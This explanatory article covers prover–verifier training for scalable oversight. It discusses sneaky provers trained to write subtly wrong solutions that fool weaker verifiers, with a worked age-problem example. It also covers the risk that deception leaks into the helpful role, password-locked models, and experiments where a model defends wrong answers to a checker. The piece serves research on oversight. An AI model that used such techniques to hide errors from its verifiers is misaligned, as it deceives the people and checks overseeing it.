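# Helpful and sneaky provers in one language model: how prover–verifier training works and whether the two roles stay separate

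## The two roles and the question of whether they stay separate

Prover–verifier training teaches a language model to write solutions that a weaker model can check. The stronger model, the prover, writes a solution meant to convince the weaker model, the verifier, which reads the problem and the solution and scores how likely the solution is to be correct. OpenAI's version, run on grade-school mathematics, uses a single language model for two prover roles, helpful and sneaky, with a different prompt for each. Training rewards the helpful prover for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that do so. The verifier's next round of training includes the sneaky solutions, so that the same tricks stop fooling it.

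Someone who wants a problem solved needs only the helpful prover. But the same network plays both roles, and about half of its training was for writing incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts. That training may also affect the solutions it writes when given the helpful prompt.

### Why a weaker checker might judge a stronger model

Developers train a language model by grading its outputs, which works only if the grader can tell good outputs from bad ones. This gets harder as the model becomes more capable than the grader. The problem is usually called scalable oversight, meaning the supervision of systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which quotes a similar definition, reports no documented case of a frontier AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production. Prover–verifier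 training is so far a research method.

A grader with blind spots does more harm than one who is merely slow or expensive. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that training pushes a model toward whatever earns approval, so the remaining errors cluster where reviewers are least likely to catch them. Accepting a bad answer is also worse than only withholding a reward from a good one, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) make this point about weak judges in general in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*.

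Prover–verifier games rest on the hope that checking is easier than solving. They come from interactive proofs in complexity theory, where a powerful but untrusted prover has to convince a limited but trusted verifier. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) applied this setup to neural networks and kept its conditions of completeness (some prover can always convince the verifier of a true "yes") and soundness (no prover can convince it of a false one).

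*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) adapts both conditions to worked solutions. For a problem $x$ and a solution $z$, the verifier outputs a convincingness score $v(x,z)$ between 0 and 1. Completeness requires the helpful prover's solution to every problem to be correct and score 1. Soundness requires every incorrect solution, from any prover in the same model family, to score 0. Real networks meet neither condition exactly, so the team looked for a helpful prover that is usually right and usually accepted, and a verifier that withstands a limited set of attacks. The wider aim is legibility, which is how easily a reader, human or model, can tell whether a solution is correct. The legibility tax is any accuracy a model loses by being trained to be checkable rather than only correct.

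Grade-school mathematics suits the experiment because every problem has a known answer. A program compares each solution's final number with the answer key, so the experimenters know when the verifier accepts a wrong solution. Many tasks that motivate the research, such as judging what a scientific paper implies, have no answer key.

### One problem, two solutions

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a plain-language account of the experiment, includes a problem in which Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The task is to find the father's age.

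The helpful prover correctly computes Shawna's age as 3 × 3 = 9 and the father's as 5 × 9 = 45. One sneaky solution computes Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and the father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are right, but the solution multiplies by five where the problem says "three times", so a verifier that only redoes the arithmetic will miss the error. Another sneaky solution gets Shawna's age right but gives 5 × 9 as 36, an error that anyone who redoes the multiplication will catch.

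The role prompt is the text that assigns the model its role. Kirchner and colleagues gave both roles the same instruction, to explain the solution step by step, and added a block for the sneaky role. In that block they announced a "dishonest mode", asked for a subtle flaw as a study aid, and forbade the model to point the flaw out. Kim and Lee (2026) built a variant of the method in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. Their sneaky prompt is blunter, naming deception as the goal and describing a game against a verifier. Whether the prompt frames the task as tutoring or as a contest may affect what the model learns.

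Under the idealised reward, a solution whose correctness fits the prover's role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky) always gets a higher reward than one that doesn't fit. Among solutions that fit, a higher verifier score brings a higher reward, so the prover is rewarded for being convincing in both roles.

The two roles inevitably share some abilities. To avoid the right answer, a sneaky prover must in effect solve the problem first, though Kim and Lee remove this step by putting the correct answer in its prompt. Researchers agree that both roles use the same arithmetic and the same reading of English, but they dispute whether the roles also share the skill of misleading a checker.

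### What training changes and what a prompt changes

A language model consists of a large table of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to turn any text into probabilities for the next piece of text. The prompt is part of the input text, so changing it does not change the weights.

In reinforcement learning, the prover writes several solutions to a problem under one of the role prompts, the verifier and the answer key together determine a reward for each, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the better-rewarded solutions more probable. This repeats for thousands of steps. OpenAI alternates rounds of verifier training with rounds of prover training and calls the procedure checkability training. It is related to self-play, in which a model improves by playing against itself or against an opponent that trains at the same time.

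Using one set of weights for both roles is called weight sharing, and it explains why the roles could interfere at all. Write $\pi_\theta(z \mid x, \text{role})$ for the probability that a prover with weights $\theta$ gives solution $z$ to problem $x$. Suppose a training step of small size $\eta$ moves the weights along $g$, the direction that most improves the sneaky reward. The log-probability of the same solution under the helpful prompt then changes by approximately

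$$\eta \; g \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x, \text{helpful}).$$

If this product is zero for every solution, sneaky training doesn't change the helpful prover. But the method doesn't force it to be zero, and if it is positive for convincing wrong solutions, sneaky training makes them more likely under the helpful prompt too. Helpful training counteracts this, because a wrong solution under the helpful prompt earns a poor reward. That correction acts on the training problems, and how far it extends beyond them is an empirical question. Two provers with separate weights would not affect each other in this way.

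### Having a skill and using it

A model may be able to write convincing errors but never do so unasked. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capabilities from propensities. A capability is a hidden property of a system, and having more of it always raises the system's chance of success. A propensity is a systematic tendency toward some behaviour, and either too much or too little of it can cause failure. For example, a system that communicates well but has little tendency to manipulate does worse at persuasion than its skill would suggest. Linguists have long made a similar distinction between competence and performance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to language models, which can fail to show an ability for reasons as simple as the format of the prompt.

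The distinction between skill and use can be measured by varying the prompt. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) defines a trait's expression as its average score over a model's responses, given the weights, the character the prompt requests, and the situation. The score can be low under the default prompt and high when the prompt asks for the trait. Here the trait is writing convincing errors. Its score under the sneaky prompt indicates how skilled the model is at this, and its score under the helpful prompt indicates how much the model uses that skill when asked to be helpful.

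*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) describes models that have certain abilities but are trained to use them only when the prompt contains a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. A sneaky role prompt might work like such a password.

When the two roles share weights, the network can plainly produce convincing errors, since it does so under the sneaky prompt. Claiming that the helpful role also has this skill must therefore mean something more. The most workable reading is that the claim describes how little effort it takes to elicit convincing errors while the helpful prompt stays in place.

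### Four candidate answers

The simplest possibility is that the role prompt selects one of two separate ways of writing, and that sneaky training leaves the helpful one unchanged. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) makes this plausible by comparing a language model to an author who can write many characters, where the prompt helps to determine which one appears. The two ways of writing need not come from two characters with opposed values. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona by values that persist across situations, even if behaviour differs between them, so an obliging tutor who explains correctly when asked to, and plants a flaw when asked to, would count as one persona.

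A second possibility is that the network learns where checkers make mistakes, and this knowledge is available under either prompt, but the helpful prover does not use it. In everyday output, this looks the same as separate behaviours. The difference shows only when the model or its prompt is changed, for instance when a few fine-tuning examples or a slight change of wording are enough to make the helpful prover write subtle errors.

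Alternatively, training may build a single skill of getting high scores from the verifier, which the network uses in both roles. Both roles are rewarded for higher scores, so the network could learn whatever raises them, such as a confident tone or a familiar layout, and treat correctness as one more requirement. The helpful prover would still be right on problems it can solve, but its wrong answers on harder problems would be more convincing than before. This could happen without a sneaky role, because a prover trained only to be helpful is also rewarded for higher scores. Marks and colleagues describe a mechanism of this type, a "router" that switches to whichever character earns reward. The system as a whole then pursues a goal that no single character has, which in their example is user engagement.

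The most worrying possibility is leakage between roles, where a change trained under one role prompt also appears under the other and the helpful prover starts to mislead. A fall in its accuracy would not establish this, because two tasks that compete for the same weights can make a model less accurate without making it deceptive. The evidence would have to show the helpful prover giving wrong answers to problems the model can solve, and supporting them with sneaky-style flawed solutions that the verifier scores highly.

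Marks and colleagues give a reason to expect leakage in some cases and not in others. They argue that training on an output makes the model more like the kind of character who would have written it in reply to that input. They compare a child praised for bullying, who learns to be a bully, with a child praised for playing a bully in a school play, who learns to act. A sneaky prover that follows an explicit request for a wrong answer looks more like the second child. This is a reason to doubt leakage, but it does not favour separate behaviours over an unused skill, because the child in the play has also learned how a bully behaves. The analogy also depends on how the network represents the request, which may differ between a prompt that calls the flaw a study aid and one that demands deception.

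These possibilities are compatible. A prover might have a general tendency to write what the verifier scores highly and also a specific skill at hiding errors, which it uses only when an unfamiliar prompt triggers it.

### Separation in the text and separation inside the network

Researchers can look for separation in the solutions themselves or in the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads and writes, and the two methods can lead to different conclusions. Kim and Lee show two outputs with the same error on a problem about a library that lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, for a total of 168. An untrained model stops at the second day's figure and answers 126, an ordinary mistake. Their trained sneaky prover also stops at 126, even though its prompt gives 168 as the correct answer. Researchers can't tell from the text alone whether the same process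 produced both errors.

Two solutions may also look different and still come from largely the same mechanisms. *R$^2$A* (2026) splits a model's behaviour into selecting a persona and carrying it out, and notes that this division describes function and does not require separate modules in the network. A model could therefore switch cleanly between roles even if they share almost all of their mechanisms.

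Researchers often study a model's internals by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property such as honesty from the model's activations. A related approach treats a character as a direction in activation space. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) computes such a direction by taking the average difference between the activations of a model's default assistant character and those of other characters. If the two roles are separate inside the model, the features active when the sneaky prover hides an error should be absent or inactive when the helpful prover writes.

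Both kinds of evidence can mislead. Kirchner and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell from a solution's text which role had written it, but such a classifier can succeed by using layout or phrasing unrelated to honesty. A probe can succeed even more easily, because the two role prompts contain different words that affect the activations, so it may be detecting only the prompt. A stronger test is to train the probe on some other form of deception and then apply it to solutions written under the helpful prompt. An even stronger test is to intervene by adding or removing a feature and see whether the solutions change.

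The table shows what each candidate predicts for the helpful prover in a model trained in both roles, compared with a prover trained only in the helpful role.

| Observation under the helpful prompt | Separate behaviours | Shared but unused skill | Shared skill of pleasing the verifier | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to problems the model can solve | No difference | No difference | Correct in both models, with similar persuasive habits | More wrong answers, with well-hidden flaws |
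| Verifier's score for wrong answers to problems that are too hard | No difference | No difference | High in both models | Higher after sneaky training |
| Fine-tuning needed to bring out convincing errors | As much as in the helpful-only model | Much less | Little in either model | Little or none |
| Activations | Error-hiding features absent | Error-hiding features present but inactive | Features tied to the verifier's score active in both roles | Error-hiding features active |

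Most of these comparisons depend on the helpful-only prover, trained for as long and against an equally strong verifier. Without it, if a helpful prover's wrong answers score well, we can't tell whether this is leakage from the sneaky role or something any model learns when its reward includes the verifier's score.

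## Theory: what the games guarantee when each prover can choose freely

The justification for prover–verifier training comes from theorems about equilibria, which are states of a game where no player can do better by changing its strategy. Anil and colleagues proved the first of these theorems for a game with one prover, which has neither a helpful nor a sneaky role.

### One prover that always argues "yes"

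Every input $x$ in this game has a correct answer $y$, either "yes" (1) or "no" (0). The prover sends a message $z$ about the input, and the verifier responds with a probability $p_v$ for each answer. Each player tries to make its own loss small:

$$L_V=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_v(y\mid x,z)\right],\qquad L_P=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_v(1\mid x,z)\right].$$

The verifier is rewarded for putting high probability on the correct answer, while the prover is rewarded when the verifier puts high probability on "yes", whether or not that is correct. So the prover helps the verifier when the correct answer is "yes" and misleads it when the correct answer is "no", without being instructed to do either. Of the four candidate answers, this game builds in the shared skill of pleasing the verifier, because the prover is rewarded only for moving the verifier towards "yes".

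The aim is a verifier that is complete and sound. Recall, the share of true "yes" cases it accepts, measures completeness, and precision, the share of accepted cases that are "yes", measures soundness.

### Who commits first

Whether play ends at such a verifier depends on the order in which the players choose their strategies, which for neural networks means their weights. If they choose at the same time, play can settle at a Nash equilibrium, where neither gains by changing its strategy while the other's stays the same. If one player commits to a strategy first and the other sees it before choosing, the matching idea is a Stackelberg equilibrium, where the follower plays its best response and the leader chooses with that response in mind. Anil and colleagues also varied when the players see the particular input, which gives eight games.

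Four of the eight fail because the verifier sees the input before it chooses its strategy. It can adopt "always yes" or "always no", whichever is right for that input, and never needs to read the prover's message.

Letting the prover commit first also fails, even if the input appears last. Suppose the input is 0 or 1 with equal chance, the correct answer equals the input, and the verifier sees only the message. The prover can either report the input truthfully or always send "2". If it commits to truthful reports, the verifier gives "yes" a probability of zero whenever the input is 0, so the prover's loss is infinite. If it always sends "2", the verifier can do no better than give each answer a probability of one half, and the prover's loss is one bit. The prover therefore has a lower loss when its message is uninformative. Anil and colleagues call this "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda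 tactic of drowning facts in noise.

When the prover and verifier choose their strategies at the same time, before the input is given, every complete and sound pair of strategies is an equilibrium. There are also bad equilibria, such as one in which the verifier ignores the prover and the prover sends useless messages. Neither can establish communication by changing its strategy alone.

Only the two games in which the verifier commits first, before it has seen the input, have no bad equilibria. If the verifier commits to a rule that can be fooled, the prover finds a message that fools it, and the verifier's loss is above zero. The verifier could bring its loss to zero by committing to a complete and sound rule, since the prover would then respond with genuine proofs wherever they exist. So a rule that can be fooled can't be the verifier's best choice.

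This argument works only if the verifier can choose a rule that is both complete and sound. In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) object that many classification problems have no such rule when the prover's message is limited in size.

### Two small experiments

Anil and colleagues tested the game on two toy tasks. They alternated updates between the players to seek a Nash equilibrium, because the gradients for a Stackelberg equilibrium require a lot of computation.

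In one task, the prover sees a single bit and sends one of 16 tokens. It cannot send token 1 when the bit is 0, so token 1 proves that the bit is 1. In the other task, the verifier must decide whether a small plus sign in a 10 × 10 image is blue. It can inspect only part of the image and relies on the prover to tell it where to look.

A verifier's accuracy during training is a poor test here, because the verifier may have learned to spot a quirk in the prover's messages that accompanies lying. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the verifier and attacked it both by training the prover further against it and by searching directly for messages it would accept.

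| Frozen verifier | Attack | True "yes" cases accepted | False "yes" cases rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in the game, token task | Either | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trained in the game, image task | Retrained prover | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trained in the game, image task | Optimised messages | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| Trained with a cooperative prover, both tasks | Either | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The paper's tables label the last column "precision", but their captions call it "specificity". It must be specificity, because a verifier that accepts every true "yes" can't have a precision of zero. The cooperatively trained verifiers' score of zero therefore means that they accepted every false claim put to them. The image-task results come from the best checkpoint of the best of four training runs, so they show that the networks can learn a robust protocol but not how reliably they learn one.

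The image prover has a single objective, which is to persuade the verifier. It sends the coordinates of the blue plus if the image contains one, and otherwise the coordinates of the patch that looks most like one. The same weights therefore produce both accurate and misleading messages, depending only on the input.

### A cooperative prover and an adversarial one

Wäldchen and colleagues split the two behaviours between two provers. Their verifier, Arthur, classifies an image from a small piece of it, which they call a feature. Merlin selects features that lead Arthur to the right class, and Morgana selects features that lead to the wrong one. Arthur's input doesn't identify which prover sent the feature, and Arthur can answer "Don't know".

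Morgana is there to stop Merlin and Arthur from inventing a private code. For example, if every picture of a boat or an island shows both sea and sky, Merlin could send a patch of sea for each boat and a patch of sky for each island. Arthur would always be right, even though neither patch shows any part of a boat or an island. Morgana breaks the code by sending the sky from a boat picture. Arthur then does best to answer "Don't know" to both sea and sky, so Merlin has to send pieces of the boats or islands themselves.

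Completeness is now the probability that Arthur classifies correctly from Merlin's feature, and soundness the probability that Morgana doesn't fool him. Both can fall short of 1, and experimenters can measure both on test data. If the error rates are at most $\epsilon_c$ and $\epsilon_s$, then

$$\Pr(M)\ge 1-\epsilon_c-\frac{\lambda}{1-\epsilon_c+\lambda/B},\qquad\text{where } \lambda=\frac{\kappa\,\epsilon_s}{\alpha}.$$

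Here $\Pr(M)$ is the average precision of Merlin's features, meaning the chance that another picture containing the same feature belongs to the same class. $B$ is the imbalance between the classes. $\kappa$ measures how strongly a dataset concentrates a group of features in a few pictures of one class while spreading them across many pictures of the other. $\alpha$ is Morgana's success rate relative to Merlin's, measured on pictures where one of Merlin's features would fool Arthur.

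A low rate of successful attacks guarantees less precision when the attacker is weak, and $\alpha$ accounts for this. Suppose both error rates are 5% and $\kappa=B=1$. If Morgana is as capable as Merlin ($\alpha=1$), the bound guarantees a precision of at least 90%. If she is only a tenth as successful ($\alpha=0.1$), the bound guarantees only about 60% for the same measured error rates.

In a test on census data, Wäldchen and colleagues trained a classifier to accept only men and penalised Merlin for revealing a person's sex. Without Morgana's pressure, Merlin signalled sex through education and working hours. When they required a soundness of at least 90%, Morgana made this hidden code unworkable. Merlin then revealed the sex feature openly or, under a heavier penalty, accuracy fell to 45%, about chance.

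This is a reason to use one language model for both roles. The sneaky prover should be about as capable as the helpful one, and sharing weights is a simple way to arrange that. In experiments with handwritten digits, the bound was closest to the measured precision when Merlin and Morgana used the same method. But the theorem treats the provers as separate functions, each free to select any features, and has no term for how training one changes the other.

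It also doesn't remove the need for a strong attacker. *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (2023) describes an auditor who measures the soundness of a commercial classifier by trying to fool it. The result is only as good as the auditor's own Morgana. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), which builds on this framework, notes that an exhaustive search for the best Morgana is infeasible on high-dimensional data.

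### The game with two roles

Kirchner and colleagues moved from yes-or-no questions to worked solutions, and made the roles explicit. Write $h(x)$ for the solution that the prover gives to problem $x$ under the helpful prompt, and $s(x)$ for its solution under the sneaky prompt. Let $c(x,z)$ be 1 if solution $z$ is correct and 0 otherwise. The verifier's utility is

$$R_V=-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(v(x,h(x)),\,c(x,h(x))\big)-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(v(x,s(x)),\,c(x,s(x))\big),$$

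where the loss $\ell(v,c)$ is zero when the score equals the truth and positive otherwise. The prover's utility averages over its two roles:

$$R_P=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,r\big(v(x,h(x)),\,c(x,h(x))\big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,r\big(v(x,s(x)),\,1-c(x,s(x))\big).$$

The second argument of $r$, which the paper calls $q$, is 1 when the solution's correctness fits the role. In symbols, the two conditions on the reward described earlier are

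$$r(v_1,1)>r(v_2,0)\ \text{ for all } v_1,v_2,\qquad r(v_1,1)>r(v_2,1)\ \text{ whenever } v_1>v_2.$$

Fitting the role thus comes before being convincing. (The reward that worked best in OpenAI's training departs from these conditions.)

Theorem 1 of the paper establishes that if the helpful prover $h$ and the sneaky prover $s$ can be any deterministic functions from problems to solutions, then a verifier and helpful prover are complete and sound exactly when they belong to a Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier as leader and the prover as follower. The proof also assumes that every problem has at least one correct and one incorrect solution, and that every problem has positive probability.

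One direction starts from a verifier $v$ and a helpful prover $h$ that are complete and sound.

1. For each problem, let $s(x)$ be any incorrect solution. By soundness, the verifier scores it 0.
2. The helpful prover's solutions are correct and score 1, so it already earns the maximum, $r(1,1)$.
3. The sneaky prover earns $r(0,1)$. Another incorrect solution would also score 0 and earn the same, and a correct one would not fit the role and would earn less.
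4. The verifier has scored every solution correctly, so its loss is zero. Nobody can improve, and the three strategies form an equilibrium.

The other direction starts from an equilibrium and rules out every way in which completeness or soundness could fail.

1. The leading verifier could have committed to scoring every solution by its true correctness, which gives a loss of zero. At equilibrium its loss must therefore be zero as well.
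2. Suppose the helpful prover is wrong on some problem. Replace its solution to that one problem with a correct one, and its reward rises, which is impossible at equilibrium.
3. Suppose its solution is correct but scores below 1. Then the verifier's loss isn't zero.
4. Suppose some incorrect solution to a problem scores above 0. The sneaky prover can't be using it already, since the verifier's loss is zero. Whatever it writes for that problem now, switching to this solution would raise its reward, so the strategies were not an equilibrium.

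Steps 2 and 4 assume that $h$ and $s$ can change independently. Step 2 changes $h$ on one problem while keeping $s$ fixed everywhere and $h$ fixed on every other problem. Step 4 changes $s$ while keeping $h$ fixed. A lookup table could make these changes, but a single language model may not be able to, because both roles and all problems share its weights.

### A game small enough to work by hand

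This example, which is not from the paper, uses the problem about the age of Shawna's father and assumes only two possible solutions, a correct one ending in 45 and a wrong one ending in 75. The reward is $r(v,1)=1+v$ and $r(v,0)=0$, which satisfies both conditions, and the verifier's loss is the squared difference between score and truth.

| Scores the verifier commits to | Helpful prover's reward for 45 / for 75 | Sneaky prover's reward for 45 / for 75 | Verifier's loss after the best responses |
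|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for 45, 0 for 75 | 2 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 |
| 1 for both | 2 / 0 | 0 / 2 | 0.5 |
| 0 for both | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 for both | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 1.5 | 0.25 |

The helpful prover always writes 45 and the sneaky prover always writes 75, so the verifier does best with the scores in the top row, which are complete and sound. Without the sneaky prover, a verifier that accepts everything would also have zero loss, since it would never receive a wrong solution. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) reaches a similar result for a simplified game that can be solved exactly, where the sneaky player strongly influences how strict the other side's acceptance threshold must be.

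A second wrong solution, ending in 36, shows why the verifier has to lead. If the sneaky prover committed to 75 first, the verifier would only need to reject 75 and could score 36 at 0.9 without any loss. That would count as an equilibrium even though a wrong solution scores well. If the verifier led, the sneaky prover would switch to 36 and expose the mistake.

If there are again two solutions but the network can't tell the roles apart, it must write the same solution in both. Writing 45 twice earns an average of $\tfrac12(1+v_{45})$, and writing 75 twice earns $\tfrac12(1+v_{75})$. If the verifier commits to scores of 1 for 45 and 0.9 for 75, the prover earns 1 from 45 and 0.95 from 75. It therefore writes 45 in both roles, and the verifier's loss is zero. This is an equilibrium, but soundness fails because the verifier gives the wrong solution 0.9. The prover never writes that solution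 in the sneaky role, so the verifier's loss doesn't penalize the high score.

Total confusion between the roles is an extreme case. A milder one is a leak, in which the helpful prover writes 75 a tenth as often as the sneaky prover does. If the sneaky prover writes 75 with probability $p$ and the verifier scores perfectly, the combined reward is

$$R_P=\tfrac12\cdot 2\left(1-\tfrac{p}{10}\right)+\tfrac12\,p=1+0.4\,p.$$

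The reward is highest at $p=1$, so the network learns to be sneaky every time, even though this makes its helpful answers wrong one time in ten. The verifier's loss is still zero, and under this constraint the outcome is an equilibrium, even though the helpful prover is imperfect. With these payoffs, sneaky training increases the network's reward as long as less than half of the sneaky behaviour leaks into the helpful role.

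The verifier in this last example gives the leaked errors a score of 0, so they lower accuracy but deceive nobody. If the verifier failed to detect these errors, the same leak would produce wrong answers that it accepts. Whether the roles stay separate matters for safety because trained verifiers are not perfectly sound. A perfectly sound verifier would reject a flawed solution under either prompt.

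Theorem 1 is therefore not evidence that the roles stay separate, because it assumes from the start that they can vary separately. It also covers only the two functions' outputs. An equilibrium helpful prover is always right on problems from the training distribution, which rules out visible leakage there, but a network with an unused ability to hide errors could produce the same outputs as one without it. Kirchner and colleagues also acknowledge that real language models are probabilistic and can represent only some of the possible functions, and that no result guarantees that training will find an equilibrium efficiently.

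*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) gives a theoretical result for shared weights, in a zero-sum game where one model plays both sides and each output receives a score for both. The proof covers GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares each output's reward with those of others in its group. If both sides' scores go into the same group, the updates towards and away from each output cancel, and the model learns nothing about strategy from the game. The result does not extend to separate copies of the model or to roles whose rewards form separate groups. OpenAI's prover writes solutions under one role prompt at a time, and training compares them within that role, so this exact cancellation does not apply.

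### Correctness and checkability as separate conditions

Kim and Lee object to the definition of completeness in Theorem 1. It requires the helpful prover to be right on every problem as well as convincing, so a model that solves 80% of problems and gives an easily checked proof for each of those would fail it. They split the requirement into three conditions:

- Correctness: every answer the prover gives is right.
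- Completeness: whenever its answer is right, the verifier's score is 1.
- Soundness: whenever a solution is wrong, whoever wrote it, the score is 0.

A prover is checkable if some verifier meets the conditions of completeness and soundness. By these definitions, the pair in the leak example above is still complete and sound and fails only on correctness, which better describes what went wrong. However, a prover that is never right satisfies completeness automatically, so any claim of checkability should be reported with the prover's accuracy.

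Kim and Lee built a game around this split. A solver, trained only for correctness and then frozen, produces a solution, and a translator rewrites it so that the verifier can check it. The translator has a faithful role, which must keep the solver's answer, and a sneaky role, which must argue for a wrong one. They prove that the verifier-leading equilibria are exactly the cases where the faithful translator keeps every answer and the verifier is complete and sound.

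The change brings the two roles closer together when the solver is wrong. The faithful translator's utility then rises with the verifier's score for the wrong answer, and Kim and Lee state in their proof that both translators are trying to trick the verifier. The theorem doesn't cover the reward they actually train with, which reverses the sign in these cases so that the faithful translator gets a lower reward for being more convincing.

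To show that the verifier's loss is zero at equilibrium, their proof also explicitly assumes that some verifier classifies every solution perfectly. Kirchner and colleagues make the same assumption without stating it. In grade-school mathematics, where only the final number counts, such a verifier would not need a prover, because it could solve every problem itself by trying one number after another. The proof would still work if some verifier accepted at least one correct solution to each problem and rejected all incorrect ones, which is close to what Anil and colleagues assumed. Whether a small language model can meet this weaker condition is an empirical question.

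### The cost of demanding zero errors

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) examines which problems the protocol of Anil and colleagues could handle even with ideal players. Its prover sends one message, and the theorem requires a verifier that no message can fool. These restrictions limit the protocol to NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a deterministic checker can confirm quickly. Interactive proofs get much of their power from allowing the verifier to ask random questions and to be wrong with a small probability. With many rounds of questions, they can handle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory, which researchers believe is far larger than NP. Merlin–Arthur classifiers correspond to a class between the two, MA, in which the checker may use randomness but still receives a single message.

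When the one-message game allows errors, its equilibria no longer correspond to the valid protocols. Hammond and Adam-Day call a protocol valid if its completeness error and soundness error add up to less than 1. Their counterexample has four inputs, 0 to 3, where odd numbers are "yes". The verifier chooses randomly between two rules, so it always accepts message 1, accepts message 2 with probability 5/8, and accepts message 0 with probability 3/8. A prover that sends 1 for odd inputs and 0 for even ones gives a valid protocol, because the verifier accepts every odd number and accepts any message available for an even number with probability at most 5/8. But this protocol is not an equilibrium, because the prover can do better by sending 2 instead of 0 when the input is 2.

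They also state that an equilibrium need not be valid. Their example doesn't work as written, because they treat two of the prover's three strategies as never able to get input 3 accepted, but one of those two sends message 1, which every rule accepts. With the strategies as listed, the equilibrium is valid, so this half of the claim needs a different example.

Hammond and Adam-Day's remedy is to let the verifier ask questions over several rounds and to score both players on their worst-case errors instead of their average errors. The approximate verifier-leading equilibria of the new game are exactly the valid proof systems. Training can only approach these equilibria, because networks learn from average errors on a finite sample and Stackelberg equilibria are hard to compute. In a test on Python programs, half of them with a subtle bug, GPT-4o was the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini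 was the verifier. The new protocol and its two-prover version improved accuracy the most, by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. Hammond and Adam-Day warn in their ethics statement that training a strong prover this way means training it, at least in part, to mislead a weaker verifier. This warning applies to every game in this family.

### Soundness against whom

Classical soundness makes no assumption about how the dishonest prover works. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) uses proof systems in which the honest prover runs in a reasonable time and the verifier in even less. Soundness still holds against dishonest provers with unlimited computing power. Repeating the protocol $\sigma$ times in parallel cuts the chance of accepting a false claim to $2^{-\sigma}$. Such a guarantee would cover a sneaky prover whether or not it shared weights with the helpful one.

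Kirchner and colleagues require only soundness against provers from the same model family, and their experiments test only a limited set of attacks. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended wrong answers to graduate-level science questions in up to 12 rounds of discussion with an unsuspecting verifier, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The verifier accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs (6.1%). It did so in 18 of 198 runs (9.1%) when the prover was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence. These rates are far from a proof of soundness because they describe only two prompts given to one model. A prover trained against this verifier might find errors that it accepts far more often.

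## How OpenAI trained one model in both roles on mathematics problems

Theorem 1 treats the helpful and sneaky provers as functions that can change independently. In OpenAI's experiment, one network plays both roles with the same weights, so the details of training determine how much each role interferes with or reinforces the other.

Kirchner and colleagues begin each round of checkability training with a new verifier. They then train a new copy of the prover against it in both roles, helpful and sneaky, and add the trained prover's solutions to the next verifier's training data.

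### The models and the problems

The prover and verifier both belong to the GPT-4 family. OpenAI estimates that pretraining the prover took about a thousand times as much compute as pretraining the verifier. In other runs, the verifier's pretraining compute ranged from a ten-thousandth of the prover's to the same amount.

Before the game, both models receive a little supervised training on mathematical text, including human-written derivations, but no extensive post-training. The prover starts without the strongly trained assistant character of a commercial chatbot, so results about its two roles may not carry over to a model that has one.

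The problems come from GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. About 7,500 problems are for training and 1,000 are for testing.

Kirchner and colleagues added about 100,000 problems written by ChatGPT so that a shortage of data would not limit training. Their method resembles the one Liu, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) describe in *TinyGSM*. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a question from the GSM8K training set, without its solution, and asked for ten similar problems, each with a Python program that computes the answer. They discarded programs that would not run, but had no independent answer key to check the remaining answers against.

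OpenAI's team validated its synthetic problems but acknowledges that some labels may still be wrong. A wrong label reverses the training signal on that problem, so the helpful prover loses reward for a correct, convincing solution and the sneaky prover gains reward for the same one. The team found no significant difference in test accuracy between verifiers trained on synthetic problems and those trained on real ones, so such errors were probably uncommon.

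The team then divided the training problems at random into two equal halves, training the prover only on one and the verifier only on the other. Without this split, the verifier could memorise the answers to the prover's problems and score solutions by their last line, and the prover would have little reason to make its reasoning easy to check.

Cobbe and colleagues note that a solution that reaches the right number through flawed reasoning counts as correct, because only the final number is checked. The helpful prover can therefore earn full reward for such a solution if the verifier gives it a high score.

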